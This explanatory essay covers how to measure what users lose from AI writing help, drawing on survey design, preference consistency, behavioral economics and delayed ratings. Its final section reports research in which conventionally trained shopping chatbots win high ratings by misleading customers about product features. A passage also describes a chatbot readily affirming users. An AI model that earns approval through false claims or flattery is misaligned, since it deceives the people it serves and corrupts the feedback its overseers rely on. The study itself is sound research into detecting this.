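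The researchers' interviews with 16 regular users suggest that people who give no feedback aren't always satisfied. People held back feedback partly because they couldn't verify an answer or didn't know how to express what was wrong with it. The researchers then built a chatbot interface with six feedback aids, and 20 people gave more and better feedback with it than with ordinary ChatGPT. A specific question about loss may help in the same way, by giving users words they lacked.

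A company should invite a random sample of users and record who doesn't answer. Suppose it invites 1,000 users, 300 respond, and 120 of them (40%) report a loss. If none of the other 700 felt a loss, the true share is 12%. If all of them did, it is 82%. The true share is probably not close to either extreme, but the 300 answers can't rule that out. It is usually better to invite fewer people and follow up with those who don't respond than to invite a million and hear only from the 1% who are angriest or most grateful.

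### When an inconsistent answer is noise

The same person will sometimes answer even a well-written question differently on another day. If people have no real opinion, their answers shouldn't influence training. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that much of the feedback used in RLHF may not reflect real opinions, and they sort answers into four types.

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question.
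- A constructed preference is one that people put together on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording.
- A measurement artifact comes from the form or the task, for example when a rater misunderstands the scale or doesn't read the reply.
- A genuine preference reflects what the person actually values, though it may not be fully settled.

They propose four checks of whether a person's ratings are consistent. A person can rate the same item twice at different times, rate it under two equivalent wordings, see two replies in both orders, or rate several items that involve the same value. These checks wouldn't catch someone who always reads "helpful" as "comforting" while everyone else reads it as "informative", because that person's ratings would be consistent. To find such differences, researchers have to ask people what they took the question to mean.

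Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first check to PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which someone gave the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that a reader could fairly call balanced or evasive.

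These counts don't show how common non-attitudes are, because all 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine a reason to have a preference, so an erratic rating of a greeting would almost certainly count as a non-attitude. They may have missed a reason. PRISM participants saw several models' opening replies together, so someone might reasonably rate a plain greeting 100 next to an error message and 10 next to a wittier reply.

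The second check used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Removing inconsistent raters can change which prompts count as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms raters at the median of an inconsistency score. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and using only their ratings changed the majority verdict of "harmful" or "not harmful" for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were only random noise around a shared opinion, removing it shouldn't push the ratings in one direction.

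The filtered verdicts aren't necessarily the right ones. In simulated panels of five raters, using only the consistent half changed the majority verdict for 17 prompts compared with using everyone, but using only the inconsistent half also changed it for 11 prompts. Another weakness is that the inconsistency score measures how much a person's ratings vary among different prompts on one theme, relative to how much their ratings vary in general, and doesn't compare repeated ratings of the same prompt. Someone who carefully separates mild prompts about self-harm from severe ones could therefore score as inconsistent, while someone who rates the whole theme at 95 would score as consistent and strict. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

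A filter like this could remove people whose feedback about loss should be kept. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most people hold conflicting ideas about an issue and answer from whichever comes to mind when asked. A writer who loves an edit's clarity but misses their own jokes may click thumbs-up on Monday and thumbs-down on Thursday for the same email. A consistency check based only on the thumb ratings would treat this as noise. Two single-direction ratings, one for what the writer likes and one for what they miss, can distinguish mixed feelings from noise.

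| When the same person answers again about the same output | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Benefit and loss are both high each time, but the overall rating changes | Mixed feelings |
| The benefit or loss rating itself jumps around | Noise or a non-attitude |
| Ratings are steady with one wording but shift with another | The wording drives the answer |
| Ratings are steady, but the person explains the question in an unexpected way | A different meaning, which the checks can't detect |

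A steady overall rating doesn't prove that someone has no mixed feelings. In *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, Luttrell, Petty and Briñol report that earlier research gives only mixed support for the idea that ambivalent opinions are less stable, and they think stability also depends on how certain people are. A new rating may also be a considered one rather than noise if the person's situation has changed between the two answers, for instance because they have sent the email and received a reply.

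Repeating questions is affordable with paid raters. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't answer from memory, and recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person. At $0.50 per rating, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings adds $250 to a $5,000 bill. Users won't answer that many repeats on a feedback form in an email program, but a company can ask a random sample of them one repeated question each. This shows how reliable the question is for users as a group, but not which users are unreliable.

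### A short questionnaire and a way to test it

The following form applies these points to an email that an AI has edited. Users would see the form occasionally, after reading the edit and before sending the email, with one question per screen.

| | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overall, how satisfied are you with the edited email? | Not at all, slightly, moderately, very, completely |
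| 2 | What, if anything, would you change about it? | Open, optional |
| 3 | Leaving aside anything you dislike, how much did the edit improve your email? | Not at all, a little, a moderate amount, a lot, a great deal |
| 4 | Leaving aside anything you like, how much of your own way of writing, if any, did the edit remove? | None, a little, some, most, all of it |
| 5 | How much of what you meant, if anything, did the edit change in a way you did not want? | Nothing, a small detail, an important detail, the main point |
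| 6 | How much does it matter to you that this email sounds like you? | Not at all, a little, a moderate amount, a lot, a great deal |

Question 1 measures approval, and questions 3 and 4 are the single-direction pair. Question 6 is included because a changed style is a loss only to someone who wanted to keep it. A company might count lost voice as a reported loss if the answers are at least "some" to question 4 and at least "a little" to question 6, as long as it sets that rule before seeing the data. The form leaves out skill because a person can hardly judge it from one edit. A random subset of users could get the decoy about names after question 5.

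Before relying on the form, the company should run a split-sample test, giving different versions to random halves of a sample. It is especially unclear where question 1 should go and whether question 4 suggests a loss. To test the order, half the users would get question 1 first and half would get it last. To test question 4, half could instead answer a balanced version: "Compared with your draft, does the edited email sound more like you, less like you, or about the same?" The answers to the two versions aren't equivalent, so the fair comparison is between everyone who reports any removal on the original and everyone who answers "less like you" on the balanced version.

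To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 45% and 55%, each version needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.10² ≈ 390 people,

or 400 in round numbers. These are completed forms, so if one user in ten responds, the company has to invite 4,000 per version. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 1,560 people per version.

The company can test both order and wording on the same 800 people by splitting them into four groups of 200, one for each combination. To test order, it would compare the 400 who got question 1 first with the 400 who got it last. Half of each 400 would have had each wording. Finding out whether order matters more with one wording than with the other would take about four times as many people for an effect of the same size.

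Suppose 70% of users are satisfied when question 1 comes first and only 60% when it comes last. The loss questions changed people's ratings, either by reminding them of a real loss or by suggesting one that didn't occur. The split sample alone can't distinguish these explanations, but comparing each draft with its edited version can help. If the questions reminded people of real losses, satisfaction should fall mainly among users whose emails changed a lot. If it falls just as much among users whose emails changed only in punctuation, the questions are probably suggesting the losses, and the company should rewrite question 4 before training on the answers.

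## Finding out whether the person accepts the loss

Suppose three people fill in this form. All three are very satisfied with the edited email, report that the edit removed most of their own way of writing, and say that this matters to them. One thinks the loss is worth it to finish the email in two minutes. Another noticed the loss only when answering the question about it, and would now rather have their own version with the spelling fixed. The third would prefer to write their own emails, but every colleague sends polished ones, so a plain one would look careless.

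A company could ask whether the edit was worth it. That question is easy to ask and belongs on any longer form, but all three people might answer yes, especially if they give it little thought. Behavioral economists have developed better ways to tell them apart, mostly by offering people a real alternative and seeing what they do.

### Choosing something and being better off with it

Economists traditionally infer what people want from what they choose. If you pick apples over oranges, they conclude that you prefer apples. In a Caltech article, the economist Kirby Nielsen explains that telling you that you really like oranges more "sounds crazy." By this logic, a user who accepts an edit also accepts whatever comes with it.

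Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin questioned this logic in *Back to Bentham?* (1997) by separating two meanings of "utility." Decision utility is the weight people give to an outcome when they choose, which researchers infer from the choice. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels as it happens. Kahneman and other colleagues had shown in 1993 that the two can conflict. People held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds, and on another occasion for 90 seconds, with the water warming slightly over the last 30. Most chose to repeat the longer version, apparently because they remembered its milder ending.

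A thumbs-up is at best evidence of decision utility, which is how much the person wanted the output when they rated it. Experienced utility is how the outcome feels to them. For an edited email, that includes the relief of sending it and perhaps some embarrassment when a friend asks who wrote it, so researchers can measure experienced utility only by asking people again after they have used the text.

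How someone feels during an experience (its "experienced utility") doesn't show whether they accept a loss. A person may hate every minute of writing their wedding vows alone and still prefer to write them that way.

### Putting the loss on a scale

People can easily answer "How much would you give to keep your own voice?" carelessly, because their answer has no consequences. In 1964, Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published a method that economists call incentive-compatible, meaning that an honest answer is the best one for the person who gives it.

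Suppose a writer has an AI edit and can also see a second version that is just as clear but in their own voice. The method would work like this:

1. The writer states the most extra minutes of work they would do to get the second version.
2. A computer draws a number of minutes at random, say from 0 to 30.
3. If the number is no higher than the writer's limit, they work for that many minutes and get the second version. If it is higher, they keep the AI edit and do no extra work.

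The writer can't gain by misstating how many minutes of work the second version is worth to them. Their answer determines only whether the exchange happens, while the number the computer draws sets how many minutes they work. Suppose the second version is worth 15 minutes to them. If they say 25, the computer may draw 20, and they will spend 20 minutes on something worth 15. If they say 5, it may draw 10, and they will miss a version they would gladly have worked 10 minutes for.

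Few people would work through that reasoning for an email. A list of offers is easier. It asks the writer whether they would spend 5 extra minutes, 10, 20 or 40. The computer then picks one offer at random and carries out what the writer chose for that offer. A writer who would spend 10 minutes but not 20 values the loss at between 10 and 20 minutes, and adding an offer of 15 would narrow the range.

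We can interpret the range by comparing it with what the AI gave the writer. Suppose the only benefit was saving time. If the edit saved 30 minutes compared with writing alone, the writer is at least 10 minutes better off after counting the loss, so they made a fair trade. If it saved 5 minutes, they lost more than they gained by their own estimate, and they probably overlooked the loss when they approved the edit.

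The list should also include an offer of zero minutes. Someone who takes the second version when it takes no extra time had accepted the loss only because nobody offered them anything better. This is the easiest test to run, since a company only has to show two edits instead of one. The edits must be equally good in other respects, or the writer may be choosing the one with fewer mistakes.

Measuring the loss in minutes can understate it when someone is short of time. A writer with a train to catch may refuse to spend even five minutes, although they care a great deal about their voice. Measuring it in money avoids this problem but makes richer people's losses look larger. Either unit works better for comparing two versions of a tool on similar users than for comparing one user with another.

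### Paying to keep something and being paid to give it up

The result also depends on which version the writer starts with. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In a 1990 experiment, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a mug each. Those students wanted roughly twice as much to sell their mug as other students would pay to buy one.

The writer above already had the AI edit, so the offers measured their willingness to pay. A company could instead give the writer the version in their own voice and ask how many minutes the AI would have to save before they would switch. This would measure their willingness to accept the loss, and the same writer might now say 30 minutes.

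Willingness to accept is a reasonable measure here because the writer's draft was in their own voice before the AI changed it. But it may overstate the loss, since people may ask for a high price because they treat the question as bargaining or because giving up anything feels bad for a moment. Asking only what users would pay to get their voice back would probably make the loss look small, so a company should ask a random half of its users that question and ask the other half what they would accept for losing their voice.

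### What writers gave up for AI help

An early experiment measured how much AI writing help as a whole was worth to people in money. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) offered 379 people on Prolific a choice between two jobs. They could write an essay or a short story alone for $3, or write it with ChatGPT for an amount the researchers drew at random between $1.50 and $4.50. ChatGPT would only polish sentences for about half the participants and would write the first draft for the rest.

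Each person made one choice, so the researchers pooled the choices and estimated the pay at which half the people would take the AI job. For AI drafting, this was $2.15, so the typical participant would give up $0.85 of the $3. For polishing, they would give up only $0.10.

| | Essay | Story |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes the first draft | $0.45 | $1.24 |
| AI only polishes | $0.17 | $0.06 |

After writing, people who had used AI drafts felt less ownership of the text than those who had written alone. For essays, they also took less pride in the result, enjoyed the work less and felt less able to express themselves. Their satisfaction with the quality of the text wasn't significantly lower. People chose whether to use AI, so these differences may partly reflect who chose it, as with the heavy users in the money-essay experiment.

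The fact that people paid for the help doesn't establish that they accepted losing their sense of ownership. They set the price after a two-minute video and before writing anything, so they may not have known that the drafts would have this effect. Li and colleagues also see a possible mismatch between the price and the "true value" of the help. They suggest that publicity had raised people's expectations, that people thought mainly about saving time, or that they didn't much care about a low-stakes task.

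Time savings explain only part of the price. The researchers estimated that an average participant would need 13.7 minutes alone and 11.3 minutes with an AI draft at the reduced pay. At the solo rate, the 2.4 minutes saved are worth

2.4 × $3 / 13.7 ≈ $0.53,

which leaves $0.32 for everything else, such as less effort or a better chance at the $2 bonus for the best texts. And people paid most for help with stories, where AI drafts didn't significantly reduce the time or the mental effort. Some of them probably expected savings that never came.

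The $0.85 also isn't the price of the lost ownership, because it is the value of all the benefits people expected minus all the losses. People could have expected a large loss and a larger benefit. To isolate the loss, researchers would have to price two kinds of help that differ only in how well they preserve the writer's voice. If people gave up $1.20 for drafts in their own voice and $0.85 for ordinary ones, the $0.35 difference would be the price of the loss.

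People who were confident in their creative writing expected to lose more than they gained from having ChatGPT polish their stories. They would have needed an extra $0.36 to accept the polishing, while less confident writers would have given up $0.43 to get it. These amounts are rough because each group had only about 45 people, who made one choice each. Averaging the two groups gives a value near zero, which could be misread as nobody caring either way.

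### Showing people their own conflicts

Researchers can't tell from a price whether people considered the loss when setting that price. They can check by showing people that two of their own choices conflict and letting them decide what to do about the conflict.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried this with 110 people, mostly undergraduates, and choices between lotteries. They first presented general rules for choosing. One rule was that if you choose A from A, B and C, you should also choose A from just A and B. Participants could let the rule make a later choice for them or make it themselves, and real money depended on the decision. On average, about 85% handed the choice to each of the six sensible rules. Only about 10% did so for "control" rules that prescribed the opposite, so people weren't just agreeing with whatever they were shown.

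Everyone then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked because people often break the rules with them. People who had endorsed a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't. The software then showed them each conflict side by side. They could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. In 468 conflicts, people

- changed their choices to fit the rule 47% of the time,
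- dropped the rule and kept their choices 13% of the time,
- left the conflict in place 37% of the time,
- did something else 3% of the time.

Nielsen and Rehbeck regard the 47% as mistakes by the person's own standards.

A later check makes this result look less general. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the data rule by rule, accounting for each person having made many choices. Only two of the six sensible rules had significantly higher correction rates than their opposites. The researchers then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, using one of those two, the rule about A, B and C. People corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. In the original laboratory data, the figures were 71% and 17%. The effect is therefore probably real for that rule, but it was much smaller online.

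Leaving a conflict unresolved doesn't mean accepting it. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not have understood why their choices broke the harder rules, which involve combinations of lotteries. People also get tired. In a version of the original experiment that gave people more conflicts to review, they left 33% unresolved the first time a rule came up and 65% the last time.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used a gentler procedure that didn't ask anyone to endorse a rule. They gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical retirement investment choices and showed them the same choice in different forms, such as a two-stage gamble and a single gamble with the same odds. When a student's answers differed, the software asked whether the two situations were different enough to justify different choices. It also asked about pairs of answers that already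 agreed, to see how often people would change an answer just because they were asked about it.

Among the 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later, students revised 46.0% of the conflicting pairs toward consistency and changed 1.9% of the pairs that already agreed. Over the two sessions, the share of possible inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. One kind didn't decline, because some students kept choosing differently depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment, and they may well have meant to.

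The students' reasons are more useful here than the totals. For 45.7% of revisions, students said they had made a mistake, and for 38.4%, they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. For 56.8% of the conflicts they left in place, they said the situations were different enough, and for 24.9%, they said they liked some of the options equally. A company that recorded only whether people revised couldn't tell these reasons apart.

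### Reconsidering an edited email

A person can consistently approve an edit and report a loss from it, so a company shouldn't present the two answers as a conflict that the user needs to fix. Doing so would push people who had made a fair trade to take back one of their answers. There is a real conflict when the approval goes against something the person has said they want in general, or against a choice they made when they saw the same texts in another form.

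For example, a writing tool could ask users whether emails to their family should sound like them, even if that makes the emails less polished. If a user agreed, the tool would automatically pick the less polished version from then on, so agreeing would have a consequence. Some weeks later, the tool could show the user an email to their sister for which they had chosen the polished version themselves, highlight the changes, and ask what they would like to do.

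| What the user does | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Switches to the version in their own voice | They overlooked the loss when they chose |
| Drops the rule, or limits it to certain emails | They accept the loss, at least for emails like this one |
| Keeps both the rule and the polished version | They see this email as an exception, like both versions equally, or don't want to think about it |

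The company should ask for a reason in every case, especially the last. It would also need the two safeguards from the experiments. Some users should see a rule that few people would want, such as always choosing the version that sounds least like them, and some should be invited to revise choices that already fit their rule. If they change those choices as often as ones that conflict with the rule, the revisions are probably a response to being asked.

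Highlighting the changes should make this task easier than comparing lotteries, because a missing joke is easier to see than a difference in probabilities. But in the online replication, 51% of people endorsed the rule that was meant to be unappealing, compared with 78% for the sensible one, so many of them either misunderstood the rules or didn't read them closely. Their pay depended on their choices, and people who are trying to send an email won't read more closely than they did.

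### Habits that people would like to limit

Reconsidering an email on a quiet afternoon won't help someone who knows what they want but does something else under pressure. The chess students described earlier knew that asking the AI for help would hurt their learning, but they asked anyway. It would be odd to say that they had accepted the loss.

Economists can detect such self-control problems by offering people a way to restrict themselves, such as a lock that limits their phone use. People who want the lock, and especially those who would pay for it, expect to be tempted, because the lock is of no use to someone who expects to follow their own plans.

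In a 2020 experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital addiction*, 2026) used a phone app to track how much about 2,000 American adults used social media, browsers and YouTube. A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each of these apps, which took effect the next day. The limits were optional, but 89% of the group used them, and the group's use of the apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people in the group were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks. The effect lasted, which makes it unlikely that people were only trying out a new feature.

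The researchers also paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted and was still 12 minutes a day lower six weeks after they ended, so using an app less made it easier to use it less later. Allcott and colleagues used both results and a model of how people choose to estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate was less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of people and more than 100 for 13%.

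The volunteers weren't typical of American adults, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their own idea of how much they should use their phones. A plain settings menu would probably have had less effect. But in the original *Digital Addiction* paper, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) found that people are partly unaware of their lack of self-control, so their interest in limits may understate the problem.

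A writing tool could offer a similar limit. For example, users could stop the AI from drafting anything until they have written 100 words themselves. Changes to this setting would take effect the next day, so users couldn't switch it off on impulse. Someone who approves every draft, reports that their writing is getting worse and then turns on the limit has not accepted the loss. If they ignore the limit instead, they may have accepted the loss, or they may not realize how often they give in and let the AI draft.

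This test is about how much people use a tool, while a rating is about one output. Allcott and colleagues point out that people can use a product more than they would like and still benefit a lot from it. Every thumbs-up a person gives an AI draft may be correct, because one more draft barely affects their skill. They may still wish they had asked for 50 drafts this year instead of 500, and they can't express that by rating any single draft lower.

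### Products that people use because others do

The colleague who polishes emails with the tool to keep up with the office does so on purpose, not from a lack of self-control. No amount of reflection would change their choice, because being the only one without the tool would hurt them. If asked about giving it up, they would appear to value it highly.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students to value TikTok or Instagram under different assumptions about what other students would do. They used a list of offers based on the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method. Students first said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then answered again, assuming that all participating students at their university would be paid to deactivate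 too. Finally, they said whether they would want everyone's accounts deactivated, including their own, and what they would pay or need to receive for that. The researchers truthfully told students that the joint deactivation would go ahead if the study could recruit two thirds of the students at a university.

| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they wanted for quitting alone | $59 | $47 |
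| Payment they wanted if the others were quitting too | $40 | $36 |
| Amount they would pay to have everyone quit, themselves included | $28 | $10 |
| Share who would be better off if the product didn't exist | 64% | 48% |

People usually demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. That gap affects the size of the amounts, but it can't easily explain why people demanded money in one case and offered it in the other. When asked why they kept using an app they wished didn't exist, people most often cited fear of missing out. A general dislike of technology companies or of people staring at phones doesn't seem to explain the answers, because students who were asked the same kind of pricing questions about map apps wanted to keep them. Bursztyn and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion in the version they published in 2025.

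The students weren't sure the joint deactivation would happen, and for Instagram they put the chance at about 45%. But those who thought it more likely were even more eager to be rid of the app, so doubt probably made the result look weaker than it was.

The same questions would work for AI help with cover letters. An applicant might ask for $60 to give it up for a month while other applicants kept it, but pay $10 for a month in which nobody had it. They would sincerely approve each letter, because the AI's letter is their best option when everyone else has one, even though they would rather nobody had one. An employer could test this with real consequences by letting a team vote on whether to go a month without AI editing.

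A gifted writer may want everyone to give up AI because their own letters would then stand out, rather than because using it makes them lose their voice. This competitive motive matters less for social media. So the answers about the group are evidence of a loss under pressure only when the same person also reports a loss from their own use.

### Whether there is a true preference to find

These methods seem to assume that people have a settled preference about their own voice, and that haste, temptation or pressure hides it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticized this assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). In their view, many behavioral economists picture each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and try to recover what the inner agent wants by removing the shell's errors. Infante and colleagues object that psychology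 gives no reason to believe in such an agent.

Their objection is stronger than the familiar point that preferences are hard to measure. Imagine a person with unlimited attention, memory and willpower who wants cake when it is at the front of the cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit is there. Their desires depend on the situation, as most people's do. They have made no error of fact or logic, so removing errors won't reveal which desire is the real one. Similarly, a writer may prefer the polished email at the office and their own version at home that evening, and be thinking clearly both times.

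The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in 2016 that economists can use the idea of a purified preference without believing that it exists in the mind. In Benjamin and colleagues' summary of his reply, a purified preference is an account of what matters most to a person, which that person "can affirm or dispute." Hausman also saw that such an account is of little use if nobody can learn about it from what people do. Benjamin and colleagues offer their reconsideration procedure as one way to learn about it.

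Their data give this hope modest support. If the students had only been tidying up their answers, they could have settled on one set of choices in the first session and a different set in the second. Their choices in the two sessions, held a few weeks apart, matched 68.1% of the time before reconsideration and 72.2% afterward. So the students moved slightly toward the same preferences, but more than a quarter of their reconsidered choices still differed between sessions. Many students also said that the questions had changed what they wanted, which fits the objection better than the idea that the questions revealed a hidden preference.

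In *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences*, Ferreira distinguishes inconsistent choices that people identify with from those they consider mistakes. A writer who wants polish at work and their own voice at home may endorse both choices, in which case there is nothing to correct. A user who finds that an edit removed their jokes and says "I didn't mean to send that" has made a mistake, and researchers can call it one without a theory of inner agents. On this view, researchers should check whether people endorse their choices instead of treating consistency as the goal.

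That is enough for most purposes here, because a person can give a reflective judgment even if no deeper preference lies beneath it. But the objection limits what a company can claim. Suppose users have the same information and equal time to think, yet they stand by whichever version they saw first, the polished one or their own. Then neither group's answers show what users really want. The company would do better to keep offering both versions and let people choose each time, which is close to what Sugden recommends for economic policy.

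## Asking again after the output has been used

Someone choosing between two versions of an email can compare the wording but can't see how the recipient will react. Some losses appear only after the person has sent the message, followed the advice or tried to work without the tool. For example, Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had written or coached, and often regretted it immediately.

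A delayed rating can record what people learn this way. But it is a new judgment with its own errors, so a company can't treat it as the correct version of the first rating.

### What people find out later

Advice can fail without anyone regretting it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. They rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale for making them feel better than people who had not followed it.

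The gap was just as large among people who had followed suggestions about their hobbies, and by then the two groups' well-being was about the same. The advice did no lasting good compared with a chat about hobbies. No individual user could have known that, and a company that asked only the people who had followed the advice would conclude that it worked.

People notice a missing skill only when they have to manage without the tool. The closest evidence is about attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Their sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. People might likewise change their answer about a skill when they are about to need it.

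### A second rating in everyday use

Gebreegziabher and colleagues built a browser extension called BITE that asks people to rate the same chatbot reply twice. It works in four steps.

1. After a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, a language model checks whether the topic is one of nine, such as travel, shopping or drafting emails. If it is, a pop-up asks the user to rate the reply from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, accuracy, relevance, trust, clarity and harm.
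2. BITE then checks the emails the user opens in Gmail for one on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation.
3. A match triggers a second pop-up, which shows the original exchange and a summary of the user's related activity. It asks whether the conversation influenced the user's decision and whether they would now rate it differently.
4. The pop-up also asks for permission to share the user's browsing history from the time between the conversation and the email. Until the user agrees, this record of sites, page titles and times stays on their computer.

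In the third step, BITE uses a crude test that matches the two texts only if more than half of the different words in them appear in both. A booking confirmation with 60 different words can't match a conversation with 200, because even a complete overlap gives only 60 / 200, or 30%. BITE therefore probably misses many of the events it is meant to find. A match also doesn't prove that the user acted on the reply, as the researchers acknowledge.

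Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework. Of the 182, 71 received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first.

| Question | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harm | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

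The p-values suggest that the researchers compared people rather than single ratings, and that all 29 falls in clarity came from about four people. If the 29 falls were independent, the p-value would be less than one in a million. The reported 0.068 is what the test gives for four people who all moved in the same direction, and 0.083 fits three people who moved by the same amount. Comparing people is the right approach, because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other.

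The result for trust is weak too. With five independent questions and no real change, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). In a group of eight, one or two unusual people could also produce the pattern. If the first ratings were mostly 4s and 5s, they had more room to fall than to rise. The repeated questions may also have lowered trust, since one participant said the surveys had made them notice how readily the chatbot affirmed them. The study shows that researchers can collect delayed ratings during ordinary use, but not how often people in general change their minds or in which direction.

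The interviews show more clearly what a second rating can add. One participant, a realtor, trusted ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy completely and emailed colleagues about it. A colleague replied that the policy was no longer in force, and the realtor lowered the rating. The realtor could not have known to give the lower rating during the conversation without checking the policy.

### Questions about voice and skill

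BITE has no question about whether a text still sounds like the user or whether the user could have written it alone, even though most of the conversations were about homework. "How harmful was the response?" might detect either loss, but people will probably take it to mean dangerous or offensive content. The following questions would cover both losses.

| When | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
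| After sending an edited email | Reading the email again now, how satisfied are you with it? | Not at all, slightly, moderately, very, completely |
| | How much of your own way of writing, if any, did the edit remove? | None, a little, some, most, all of it |
| | How much, if at all, do you wish you had worded the email differently? | Not at all, a little, a moderate amount, a lot, a great deal |
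| | If you had to write a similar email tomorrow, what would you do? | Use AI the same way, use it but change more, write it alone, not sure |
| After doing a task without AI | Compared with before you used AI for such tasks, how easy was this one? | Much easier, a little easier, the same, a little harder, much harder, can't tell |
| | How much does it matter to you to be able to do this without AI? | Not at all, a little, a moderate amount, a lot, a great deal |

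The first two questions closely match those on the form users fill in before sending, so a company can compare the answers. Someone who reports lost voice but would use AI the same way tomorrow may well have accepted the loss, though they may also feel they have no choice.

### Showing raters the consequences first

A rater normally has to guess how a chatbot's reply will work out, and the reply itself influences the guess, so a chatbot can get a high rating by raising false hopes. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a "world model" first simulates what happens when the person acts on the reply, and the rater judges only after seeing the result. The world model doesn't rely on what the chatbot claimed, so exaggerating doesn't raise the rating. The consequences are simulated because real ones take time, and because letting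 a chatbot mislead people just to see what happens would be unethical.

The main test was a simulated shop. A customer wants, say, the cheapest television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the features of the three on offer. The customer asks the chatbot about them, then either leaves or buys one and learns whether it has 8K. A large language model played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose which of two shops had given better service. The researchers trained small chatbots on 10,000 of these choices.

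The score for real benefit to the customer was −1 for buying a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. Ratings in the table run from −1 to 1.

| How the chatbot was trained | Average rating | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after an outcome simulated by a large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
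| Ratings after an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. Before learning the outcome, both groups were about equally satisfied, averaging 3.74 out of 5 with the conventionally trained chatbot and 3.69 with the RLHS one. After buyers learned whether their purchase had the required feature, average satisfaction was 2.65 with the conventional chatbot and 3.71 with the RLHS one. The regret rate, measured by whether buyers returned their purchase, was 64% with the conventional chatbot and 23% with the RLHS one.

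This is strong evidence that people can give a rating that doesn't reflect a loss they recognize minutes later. But the loss came from a false claim about a product, and participants learned the claim was false from an on-screen message in a five-minute study, rather than from living with the wrong television.

The method also depends on what information the simulator has. The smaller model did nearly as well as the large one, but their task of checking a feature against a list was easy. A model would need information about a sister to simulate her reaction to an email, and even more about the writer to predict whether they will miss their own jokes.

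A simulation can also leave out what the person could have had instead. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The RLHS chatbot mentioned only a $950 model, although another suitable one cost $770. The customer bought the $950 model and could confirm that it had the right racks, but had no way to learn that they could have saved $180. Similarly, a writer who never sees a polished version in their own voice may not realize that they could have had one.

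The simulated raters need checking too. They agreed with the majority of human raters in all ten scenarios that Liang and colleagues tested, but with so few scenarios, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 70%. Further training can also make a simulator less accurate. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a language model that accurately predicted what would happen when a robot pushed an object. After further training on comparisons from a truthful judge, the probability it assigned to outcomes that never occur rose by 33 to 43 percentage points. A company that wants to simulate consequences should therefore keep testing its simulator against what actually happens.

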